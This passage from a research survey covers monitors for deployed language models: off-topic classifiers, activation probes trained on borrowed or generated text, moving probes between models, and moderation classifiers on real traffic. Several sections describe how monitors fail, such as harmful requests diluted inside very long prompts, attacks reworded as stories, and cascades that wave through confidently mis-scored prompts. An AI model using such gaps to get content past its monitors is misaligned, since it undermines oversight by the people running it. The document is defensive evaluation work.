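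The classifier reads both the system prompt *S* and the user's prompt *U*, because a classifier that read only *U* would have to label it the same way for every system. The output F(*S*, *U*) is 1 if *U* is off-topic for *S*, and 0 otherwise.

### A question about diet

Suppose a customer asks a health insurer's assistant how much fibre to eat each day. The table shows how the label depends on the system prompt.

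| User's prompt | "Answer questions about our health plans." | The same, plus "Give general wellness tips." | The same, plus "Do not give dietary advice." |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much fibre should I eat each day? | Unclear | On-topic | Off-topic |
| Does my plan cover a dietitian? | On-topic | On-topic | On-topic |
| Write me a Python program. | Off-topic | Off-topic | Off-topic |

With the shortest instructions, the fibre question is relevant if the domain is health but not if it is insurance. Because the instructions leave the domain unclear, two careful raters could disagree, and a third rater or a larger model wouldn't settle the matter. The developer has to add a sentence to the instructions to settle it.

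Suppose the instructions forbid dietary advice. A reply that recommends 30 grams of fibre is then off-topic, while one explaining that the assistant can only discuss health plans is a correct refusal. An on-topic prompt can also get an off-topic reply, as when the customer asks whether the plan covers a dietitian and the assistant writes a week's menu.

A classifier that reads only the instructions and the prompt fails to flag the menu because it never sees the reply. It also flags the fibre question when the assistant has correctly refused to answer, which is useful for blocking prompts but misleading as a count of bad replies. A classifier that compares the reply only with the prompt would accept "30 grams" because it answers the question, and flag the correct refusal because it doesn't. A classifier for replies therefore has to compare them with the instructions. It often needs the prompt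 too, since a reply like "Yes, that's fine" could be about anything.

### Two million generated pairs

Chua and colleagues wanted a classifier that would be ready before a new system had any users. They had GPT-4o write system prompts and, for each one, on-topic and off-topic user prompts. To vary the results, they changed the subject, length and language and added random words to their requests to GPT-4o. This produced more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic. They used about 17,000 of the pairs for training and validation.

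They fine-tuned two small models. The cross-encoder, based on RoBERTa, reads the system prompt and the user's prompt as one sequence, so it can compare their words directly. The bi-encoder, based on an embedding model with 33 million parameters, converts each text into numbers separately. Additional layers then compare the two sets of numbers and reduce each to a single vector, and a final layer classifies the pair.

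The table compares them with other methods on 17,201 held-out pairs.

| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier, without fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of the two texts' embeddings | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

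GPT-4o mini matched the bi-encoder's F1 without fine-tuning, so the test was probably easy. Fine-tuning did reduce false positives. On balanced data, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 5% for GPT-4o mini and 1% for the fine-tuned models.

The fine-tuned models also did well on pairs written by other language models. On 326 pairs from Gemini and Claude, both classifiers had a recall of 0.99. On pairs from Llama 3.1, recall was 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder, each five points lower than on GPT-4o's pairs. These results are some evidence that the classifiers had not simply learned GPT-4o's style, but they do not show how the classifiers would handle prompts written by people.

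Chua and colleagues also checked the cross-encoder's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the observed share of off-topic prompts. It was well calibrated on the held-out pairs, but half of those were off-topic. If only 5% of a real system's prompts were off-topic and nothing else changed, a prompt with a score of 0.6 would have about a 7% chance of being off-topic. Chua and colleagues report that the agency typically uses thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. These may work well, particularly if most scores are close to 0 or 1, but developers should not read the scores as probabilities.

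### Harmful prompts with random instructions

To test on external data, Chua and colleagues took prompts from four safety datasets and paired each with a random system prompt from their own collection. They counted a harmful prompt as correctly classified if the model labeled it off-topic.

| Dataset | Recall, cross-encoder | Recall, bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
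| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Localised harmful prompts | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The cross-encoder did better than the bi-encoder on the generated pairs, but the bi-encoder did better on all four outside datasets. A developer who used the generated test to choose between them would have picked the model that did worse on the outside datasets.

The high recall is weak evidence that the classifier detects harm. A request for malware is unrelated to most system prompts, so a classifier can flag it just by detecting that the two texts are about different things. If someone asks a pharmacy's assistant for the lethal dose of a drug, the request is dangerous but on-topic, so a perfect off-topic classifier would not flag it. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 1.00.

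JailbreakBench does include harmless prompts, and the cross-encoder had an AUC of 0.80 on it, compared with 0.92 for the bi-encoder. These figures are hard to interpret because a harmless prompt with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too. A classifier that applied the definition of off-topic perfectly would flag both harmful and harmless prompts and have an AUC of about 0.5. Chua and colleagues do not explain why they count the harmless prompts as on-topic. If they kept the dataset's labels, the bi-encoder must have been responding to signs of harm as well as to relevance.

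Random pairing is also an easy way to make training data. A developer with on-topic prompts for many systems can shuffle them among the systems, and nearly every new pair will be off-topic. But shuffling rarely produces pairs like the fibre question and the health insurer, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

### A fixed list of requests

Before chatbots used large language models, many matched each message to an "intent", such as checking a balance or cancelling a card. A message that matched no intent was out of scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this problem, now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 queries that crowd workers wrote for 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Researchers still test on it, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary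 Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

The labels in CLINC150 apply to the user's query, and a classifier needs only the query as input because the scope is the same for every query and the classifier learns it in training. A fixed list of intents would also settle the fibre question, which is out of scope unless the developer has included an intent for it. However, any change to the list requires retraining the classifier.

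Out-of-scope queries were hard to collect. Some were failed attempts to write a query for one of the intents. Larson and colleagues also asked workers for queries on other subjects, but only about 69% of those were out of scope.

Out-of-scope queries were also difficult to detect. With 100 out-of-scope training examples, BERT classified 97% of in-scope queries correctly but caught only 40% of out-of-scope ones. With 250 examples it caught 59%, and the best system in the study caught 66%. All these scores are for queries collected in the same way as the training data, so they do not measure transfer.

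Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, showed how much the choice of out-of-scope queries matters. They looked at 100 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150 and found only four related to banking, so most are easy for a banking chatbot to detect. To make harder ones, they removed five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents that resembled the other ten. A question about when a bill was due, for example, became out of scope, while one about the amount stayed in scope.

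RoBERTa, trained on five examples of each remaining intent, caught 97.0% of CLINC150's general out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the near-topic ones, a miss rate about seven times as high. Hiding the most common shared words left most of the confusion in place, so shared words did not fully explain the mistakes.

Developers can produce near-topic examples more cheaply by having a language model write them. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used ChatGPT to write out-of-scope queries that resembled in-scope ones. Existing classifiers performed poorly on these queries, and the researchers report that training on such data can make classifiers more robust.

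*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a training method that needs only in-scope queries. The language model is given a query and a short list of possible intents, and if the list omits the correct intent, the right answer is "out of scope". The same query can therefore be in or out of scope depending on the list, so the model has to use both the query and the list. A developer could apply a similar method to system prompts by adding or deleting the sentence that covers a particular request.

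### Conversations that drift

People often change the subject gradually during a conversation. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA generated 1,080 conversations between users and assistants, covering 540 tasks in areas such as health, tax and travel. For each conversation, a language model wrote five "distractors", off-topic messages from the user, and chose where to insert them. The correct response to every distractor was a standard refusal.

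Sreedhar and colleagues used this data to train the chatbot itself, not a separate classifier. The labels describe the user's messages, but the chatbot was scored on its replies by a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario". This method would miss a reply that steered the user back to the subject in other words, and would wrongly count a reply that apologised and then answered the question.

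The researchers tested on banking conversations because the training data contained none. Two experts also wrote 100 distractors for 20 of these conversations.

| Model | F1, distractors written by GPT-4 | F1, distractors written by experts | Recall, distractors written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.815 | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| NVIDIA's model, trained on GPT-4's data | 0.993 | 0.840 | 0.747 |
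| NVIDIA's model, trained on Mixtral's data | 0.938 | 0.870 | 0.949 |

Training on generated conversations also helped with distractors written by human experts, but the model trained on GPT-4's data still missed about 25% of them, compared with fewer than 1% of GPT-4's distractors.

Measured by similarity in meaning, the experts' distractors were closer to the preceding message than GPT-4's were. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book changes the subject abruptly, while a question about beaches near Miami changes it subtly. The fibre question is also subtle, because health connects it to insurance.

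Different definitions of "off-topic" may also explain some of the loss. Each distractor broke a rule in the instructions, but some rules were about tone or style rather than topic. About 23% of the experts' distractors broke a rule of this kind, compared with 4% of GPT-4's. Chua and colleagues would not necessarily count such messages as off-topic.

The model trained on data from Mixtral, a weaker language model, caught more of the experts' distractors but also refused more on-topic messages, so its precision was 0.80 instead of 0.96. Mixtral had often labelled on-topic messages as distractors. Sreedhar and colleagues filtered out many of these errors, but any that remained would have taught the model to refuse on-topic messages.

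NVIDIA also offers a separate classifier, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that it trained on the Mixtral conversations. It reads the instructions and the whole conversation, but labels only the user's last message. In the insurance example, it would not flag the week's menu. If the user then sent another message, it would judge only that message.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between obvious and disguised cases. They gave 20 open-weight models system prompts for 21 different assistants and tested whether they refused off-topic questions. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plain exam questions, but 71% of the same questions after another language model had reworded them to look relevant to the assistant's task. The test measures how often the models themselves go off-topic, not how well a classifier would detect it.

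### Tests on real messages

Few studies test off-topic classifiers on real traffic, and those described here test only users' messages. Chua and colleagues' classifier has been in use inside the Government Technology Agency since September 2024, but they give no accuracy figures from that use.

For *HINT3* (2020), Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues collected the first messages that users sent over 15 days to the chatbots of a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and a gaming company. Experts wrote the training queries in imitation of users. The best systems reached an overall accuracy only in the low 70s. Even with a threshold so low that the systems rejected very little, the best in-scope accuracy ranged from 67% to 84%, compared with over 90% on CLINC150.

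Out-of-scope messages made up 42% of the traffic to the mattress shop, 54% for the supplement seller and 72% for the gaming company. These figures include messages in other scripts or in a mixture of languages, and reasonable questions that the chatbot had no prepared answer for, such as whether people with diabetes could take a supplement. A modern assistant for the same shop might treat that question as on-topic, so the figures do not give a base rate for today's systems. If today's base rate were this high, precision would be much less of a problem than it is for unsafe replies.

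Annotators also found the boundaries difficult, agreeing on only 73–80% of the messages, partly because the intents overlapped. Experts labeled a question about deliveries during a Covid lockdown as out of scope, but all four commercial platforms in the test treated it as a question about delivery areas. Near-topic examples are more useful for training than random pairs, but their labels are also more likely to be wrong.

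Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested a classifier for a JPMorgan Chase chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They define an off-topic guard as one that checks the user's query and the AI's reply against a topic definition written for the application. The insurer would have to decide whether its definition allows the fibre question. However, Lakara and colleagues tested only a guard for queries.

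The training data consisted of 250 acceptable queries from real users and 250 off-topic ones from a language model, so a classifier can tell the classes apart by whether a person or a machine wrote the text. To make that harder, a second language model compared real and generated queries and explained how it had told them apart. A third then rewrote the generator's instructions to remove those signs from its queries, and the process repeated.

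The test used 200 real queries that people had labelled, 46 of them off-topic.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained on Fence data | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-1B, trained on data generated in one pass | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions, not fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Flagging nothing | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Repeatedly revising the generated queries raised macro-F1 by 21 points, which suggests that the shortcut had hurt performance. A classifier that relies on the shortcut will accept nearly every query if all the test queries look human-written. The classifier trained on queries generated in a single pass scored about the same as one that flags nothing.

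The Fence classifier was better but still weak. Its scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones, so roughly half its flags were wrong even though 23% of the queries were off-topic. Its F1 for off-topic queries was therefore about 0.48, compared with 0.99 for Chua and colleagues' cross-encoder on generated pairs. The two studies used different models and training data as well as different tests, so the gap does not measure how much performance drops when a classifier moves to real traffic.

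## Probes trained on borrowed text

To train an activation probe on a proxy corpus, a developer runs each borrowed text through the monitored model, records its internal states, and fits a small classifier to them. The model already computes these states when it answers users, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

### From internal states to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The developer chooses one layer, often near the middle. If *x*ⱼ is the vector for token *j* in a text of *n* tokens, the standard linear probe computes

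score = *b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ,

where *w* contains one weight for each number in the vector and *b* is an offset. The probability that the text is unsafe is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training is ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels.

A probe might transfer better than a text classifier because the monitored model was already trained on forums, news, code and conversations. If the model's internal states represent a request to hurt someone similarly across these sources, a few hundred borrowed examples could be enough to train the probe well. The probe also has only about 4,000 weights, so it can memorise less of its training text than a guard model with billions.

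But the internal states also reveal a text's style, length and subject, and Fomin found that they usually reveal the dataset it came from. Logistic regression will use any of these that separates the two classes in training. The monitored model also did not write the borrowed replies, and its states while reading them may differ from its states while writing its own.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes with a simple text classifier that counts letter sequences. He trained both on XSTest, 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He then tested them on OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, and used no replies in either training or testing.

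| Classifier | AUC on new kinds of XSTest prompt | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four language models | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Text classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes still outperformed the text classifier on OR-Bench, but their scores fell by 0.09 to 0.24, while the classifier's fell by 0.09. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. When Tsatsos instead set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

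Counting letters is a weak rival, though. A developer would more likely be choosing between a probe and a fine-tuned or prompted language model.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call a conversation high-stakes if the text indicates that it could lead to significant harm, for example because a user wants medical advice. Some of their test conversations contain AI replies, but the label describes the situation, not the reply, so a conversation with someone in a medical emergency would be high-stakes even if the AI's reply were excellent.

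GPT-4o wrote the training texts. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the examples relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

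Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and records of tool use. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes, while those with 8 to 12 billion did about as well. Among text classifiers fine-tuned on the same generated examples as the probes, Llama-3.1-8B beat the probes and Gemma-3-12B did worse, and results varied considerably between training runs.

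This is little evidence that reading internal states makes a classifier transfer better. The probes' clear advantage is that they used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they matched.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Both figures are low for a test that should have been fairly easy, since the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as borderline or uncertain. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations too, so a probe could also score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for what is high-stakes, although people who checked a sample of the labels largely agreed with them.

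The researchers continued training the probe on real, labelled conversations from the same sources as four of the test sets. As few as 32 improved it, and with more it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Training first on the generated examples still helped when 256 real ones were available. The researchers did not fine-tune the language models on these conversations, so only the probe had this advantage.

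Hand-written tests exposed some crude mistakes. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It could miss harmful requests phrased in respectable language, such as an appeal for "responsible money laundering". Placing a harmful request after a harmless one, such as a request about planning a trip to Barcelona, could also lower the score. So the probe still relied on particular words, even though its training texts had been filtered by their wording.

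### How many generated examples

Someone should check the generated examples, so it is useful to know how many a probe needs. Checkervarty (2026) measured this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. He trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that do what the user asked. Most of the tests for the two kinds of reply pair the same prompt with a good and a bad reply, so a probe that judged only the prompt would do no better than chance.

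Four language models wrote the training conversations under two sets of instructions. The general instructions defined the target and gave one example. The detailed instructions also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives AUC averaged over the four models.

| Target | General instructions, 590 examples | Detailed instructions, 80 examples | Detailed instructions, 590 examples |
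|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

With the detailed instructions, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered probe performance by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations and 0.06 for harmful replies. The drop for instruction-following ranged from 0.08 to 0.21, depending on which model wrote the examples.

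The explanation is that examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions did little to teach a probe to detect the others. The tests covered several kinds, including refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document that the user supplied, and repeating an old answer after the user supplied new information. Checkervarty found that a probe learned any single kind of example about equally fast for all three targets, gaining half of the possible improvement from roughly 7 to 17 examples.

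He measured this by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the rest.

| Target | AUC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

From this AUC, which he calls *T*, and the number of kinds *K*, he suggests estimating how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of the one right kind:

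multiplier = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*).

For following instructions, *K* is 6. Using the real conversations, the formula gives a multiplier of about 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Using the generated ones, it gives 3, but the measured value was about 5. A developer without real conversations can calculate only the estimate from generated ones, so the formula will tend to be least accurate for the people who need it most. The three targets ranked in the same order either way.

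This study does not show that 80 examples are enough on their own, because every probe also used a separate set of labelled conversations to decide when to stop training. These sets came from the same sources as the tests and contained between 290 and 1,908 conversations for each target. As with the clean validation sets that Zhu and colleagues criticised, some of the performance may depend on data that a new system would not have. The detailed instructions also required knowledge of the test conversations. Without that knowledge, even 590 examples gave a poor probe for following instructions.

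Checkervarty did not test off-topic replies. They seem closer to his third target than to the other two, because a reply can depart from the system's task in many unrelated ways. A developer training a probe for them should probably plan to include examples of each kind.

### Replies by another author

Generated training conversations contain replies that the monitored model did not write, which researchers call off-policy data. According to Checkervarty, *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of how examples are produced varies greatly between behaviours, and is larger for those defined by the intent behind a reply than for those visible in the text itself.

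This makes sense because a probe can detect insults mostly from the words themselves, whoever wrote them. A probe for deception has to detect something about how the model came to produce a false statement, and the model's states may not contain that information when the model is only reading someone else's lie.

Harmful instructions are largely visible in the text, and one experiment found that detectors for them lost little performance when trained on another model's replies. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that follows a model's internal states token by token as it writes a reply. Unlike a linear probe, it also sorts the states into 800 recurring patterns and has a memory of earlier tokens. They built detectors for three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3), then tested whether labelled replies from one model could replace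 those from another. In all six combinations, F1 stayed within 0.055 of the score obtained with the model's own replies.

The replies all came from one benchmark, so this mainly tests a change in who wrote the replies, not in what people ask. Mishra and colleagues found that models differ in which prompts they answer harmfully, so a label inferred from the prompt can become wrong when the monitored model changes, while a label for the reply itself stays correct.

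### One request in 900,000 tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how different distribution shifts affect probes. Its probes use the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who want help with cyber attacks. They classify only prompts, and the paper leaves probes for replies to future work.

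The researchers deliberately left some kinds of prompt out of training. Even for the kinds they included, the test prompts differed from the training prompts. For example, ordinary prompts for training and testing came from different Google products. The table shows error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Kind included in training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
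|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about security | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Several turns, about security | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long, ordinary | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
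| Very long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe is the linear probe defined above. It missed nearly every attack in very long prompts, which contained collections of computer code, because averaging over so many tokens dilutes the scores of the few harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a harmful request scores 20 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, 50 of them harmful, the average is 4.25, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 raise the average only from −1 to about −0.999.

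An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens should count more. This worked on the known jailbreaks but not on the longest prompts, where hundreds of thousands of small weights on harmless tokens can still add up to more than a few large ones.

Using the highest token score instead of the average removes the dilution, but every additional token can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a prompt of 100 tokens would almost never be flagged, but one of 900,000 would be flagged about 59% of the time. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested this way caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

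The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a harmful passage can stand out but a single odd token has less effect. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, found another design with similar results. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when its training data included long prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute.

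Whether a probe had been trained on a kind of prompt did not reliably predict how well it handled that kind. The rolling-window probe was trained on attacks spread over several turns and missed 26% of them, but it missed only 2–3% of the jailbreaks and long attacks, which were not in its training data. The researchers understood the shift to long attacks well enough to design for it. None of the probes worked well on attacks rewritten as stories, which disguise the meaning itself.

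On a combined error measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, the rolling-window probe scored 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the averaging probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rolling-window probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. The paper also claims that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but its table gives that variant an error of 2.5%, which is higher than Gemini's.

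### Asking a language model only when unsure

Probes take little compute, but language models are more accurate, so developers can combine the two in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to the language model.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and leaving the rest to the probe gave a lower error than either model alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still did slightly better than Flash. The cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain, because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results.

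McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model together could beat either one alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. A cascade that ran a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of conversations did at least as well as running it on all of them. The cascade selected the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. This rule suits test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the classes. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the conversations near the median would be ordinary, and the cascade would run the language model on those.

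The language model can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, wherever the thresholds are. An averaging probe gives an attack hidden in a long file of code almost the same score as the code alone. Such a prompt would fall well below the lower threshold, so the cascade would accept it without consulting the language model. A developer who plans to use a cascade should therefore check the prompts with the lowest scores as well as the uncertain ones.

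### Moving a probe to another model

Companies replace their models often, and retraining a probe each time means running the labelled texts through the new model and testing the result. Tsatsos tested whether retraining is necessary when the new model is built from the old one. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each, and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the same base model on the output of its larger R1 model.

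Further training turned the direction from the average safe prompt's internal state to the average unsafe prompt's by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. A probe's score depends only on movement along *w*, so a model's states can shift far in other directions without affecting it. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC, so a developer should test the old probe on the new model instead of comparing the two models' internal states.

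The threshold is less likely to transfer than the order of the scores. On the base models, the probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful. On the DeepSeek successors, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38–68%, because the scores had shifted while their order had hardly changed.

An ordinary probe trained on one model does not work on an unrelated model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the results were no better than chance. The two models' vectors have the same length, but the hundredth number in one has nothing to do with the hundredth number in the other.

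To get around this, they chose a fixed set of texts as anchors and ran them through every model. They then described each new text by the angles between its vector and the anchors' vectors. The hundredth number is now the angle to the hundredth anchor in every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. The new model has to process the anchors once, but none of its replies need labels.

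For the safety tests, six models answered prompts from ToxicChat and from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies. Using the same labeller throughout kept the definition of unsafe consistent across datasets, but it also means the scores measure agreement with Llama Guard, not with people. The table shows AUC for probes that use anchors.

| Prompts behind the tested replies | Trained on the same model and dataset | Trained on another model | Trained on another model and the other dataset |
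|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.796 |
| ToxicChat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.651 |

Averaged over the two directions, the scores in Bakker and Louizos's table are 0.912 with no change, 0.850 with a new model, 0.779 with a new dataset and 0.724 with both changes. Changing only the dataset lowered the average by about 13 points and changing only the model lowered it by about 6, so the borrowed texts were a bigger problem than the borrowed model.

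Probes also transferred better from ToxicChat to BeaverTails, where they reached 0.796, than from BeaverTails to ToxicChat, where they reached only 0.651. About half of that gap exists before any transfer, because replies to ToxicChat prompts are harder to classify even for a probe trained on them. The researchers suggest that coverage explains the rest, since real conversations from ToxicChat tended to lie far from every BeaverTails anchor, and the reverse was less true. If they are right, real conversations are a better proxy for curated prompts than curated prompts are for real conversations. Most developers need the weaker direction, from curated prompts to real conversations.

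Models from families outside the original six gave less consistent results. On ToxicChat prompts, AUC was 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails prompts, AUC fell as low as 0.58, but these newer models wrote unsafe replies only 1.0–4.8% of the time. A test set of 200 replies would therefore contain only two to ten unsafe ones, too few to tell whether a low AUC is due to a failed probe or to chance.

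## Evidence from deployed systems and how to check a monitor in use

A company that already runs an AI system can test a classifier on the texts it will have to judge, as Markov and colleagues did with OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022. Their paper is the most detailed early account of how borrowed, machine-written and native training data compare on live traffic.

### Three training sets for one stream of traffic

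They trained the same kind of model on three sets. The first had about 90,000 public texts, some from academic datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic to the second. They tested the models on about 5,500 samples of that traffic and did not report separate results for prompts and replies. The table shows AUPRC.

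| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With labelled traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
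| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.713 |

In seven of the eight categories, the labelled traffic helped more than the synthetic data. Unlike the academic datasets, the traffic came from the target medium and was labelled under OpenAI's policy, but the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. For self-harm, the main problem was probably a lack of examples, since the researchers had trouble finding any public dataset on it.

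The comparison between training sets is more reliable than any single score. Self-harm made up 0.09% of a random sample of the traffic. If the 5,500 test texts were also a random sample, only about five of them concerned self-harm, which is too few for a stable AUPRC. If the researchers added more self-harm texts, the scores are higher than they would be at the true base rate.

### Synthetic data that helped and synthetic data that hurt

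The researchers created the 69,000 synthetic examples because earlier versions of the classifier had flagged the words "black women." as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made a harmless one. Neither the insult nor the name of the group was then enough to predict the label.

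Markov and colleagues also had a language model write twice as many examples as they had labelled texts. They labelled a generated text as undesired if the instructions had asked for undesired text, or if all the examples in the instructions were undesired. Adding the generated texts to the training data made the classifier worse. They suspect label noise was the cause, and point out that studies reporting benefits from such data usually started with only a handful of labels. The result dates from 2022, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

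The classifier also learned a shortcut from the borrowed texts. People who tested it before release found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". Many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets containing only short tweets, where the symbol is common. In text for an AI system, "#" often marks a heading or a code comment.

An automatic check found other faults by deleting words from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8, which showed what the score depended on. This shortened the texts from 722 characters to 16 on average. The researchers estimate that about 97% of the shortened texts were actually unsafe. Some of the rest were nearly whole texts, which suggests that the classifier had memorised them. The check can only find shortcuts that occur in the texts a developer runs it on.

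### Adversarial training on unlabelled traffic

Markov and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, using 100,000 unlabelled texts from the traffic. In their version, one part of the network scores each text and is trained to make the average scores for public texts and traffic differ as much as possible. The rest of the network learns features that keep this gap small.

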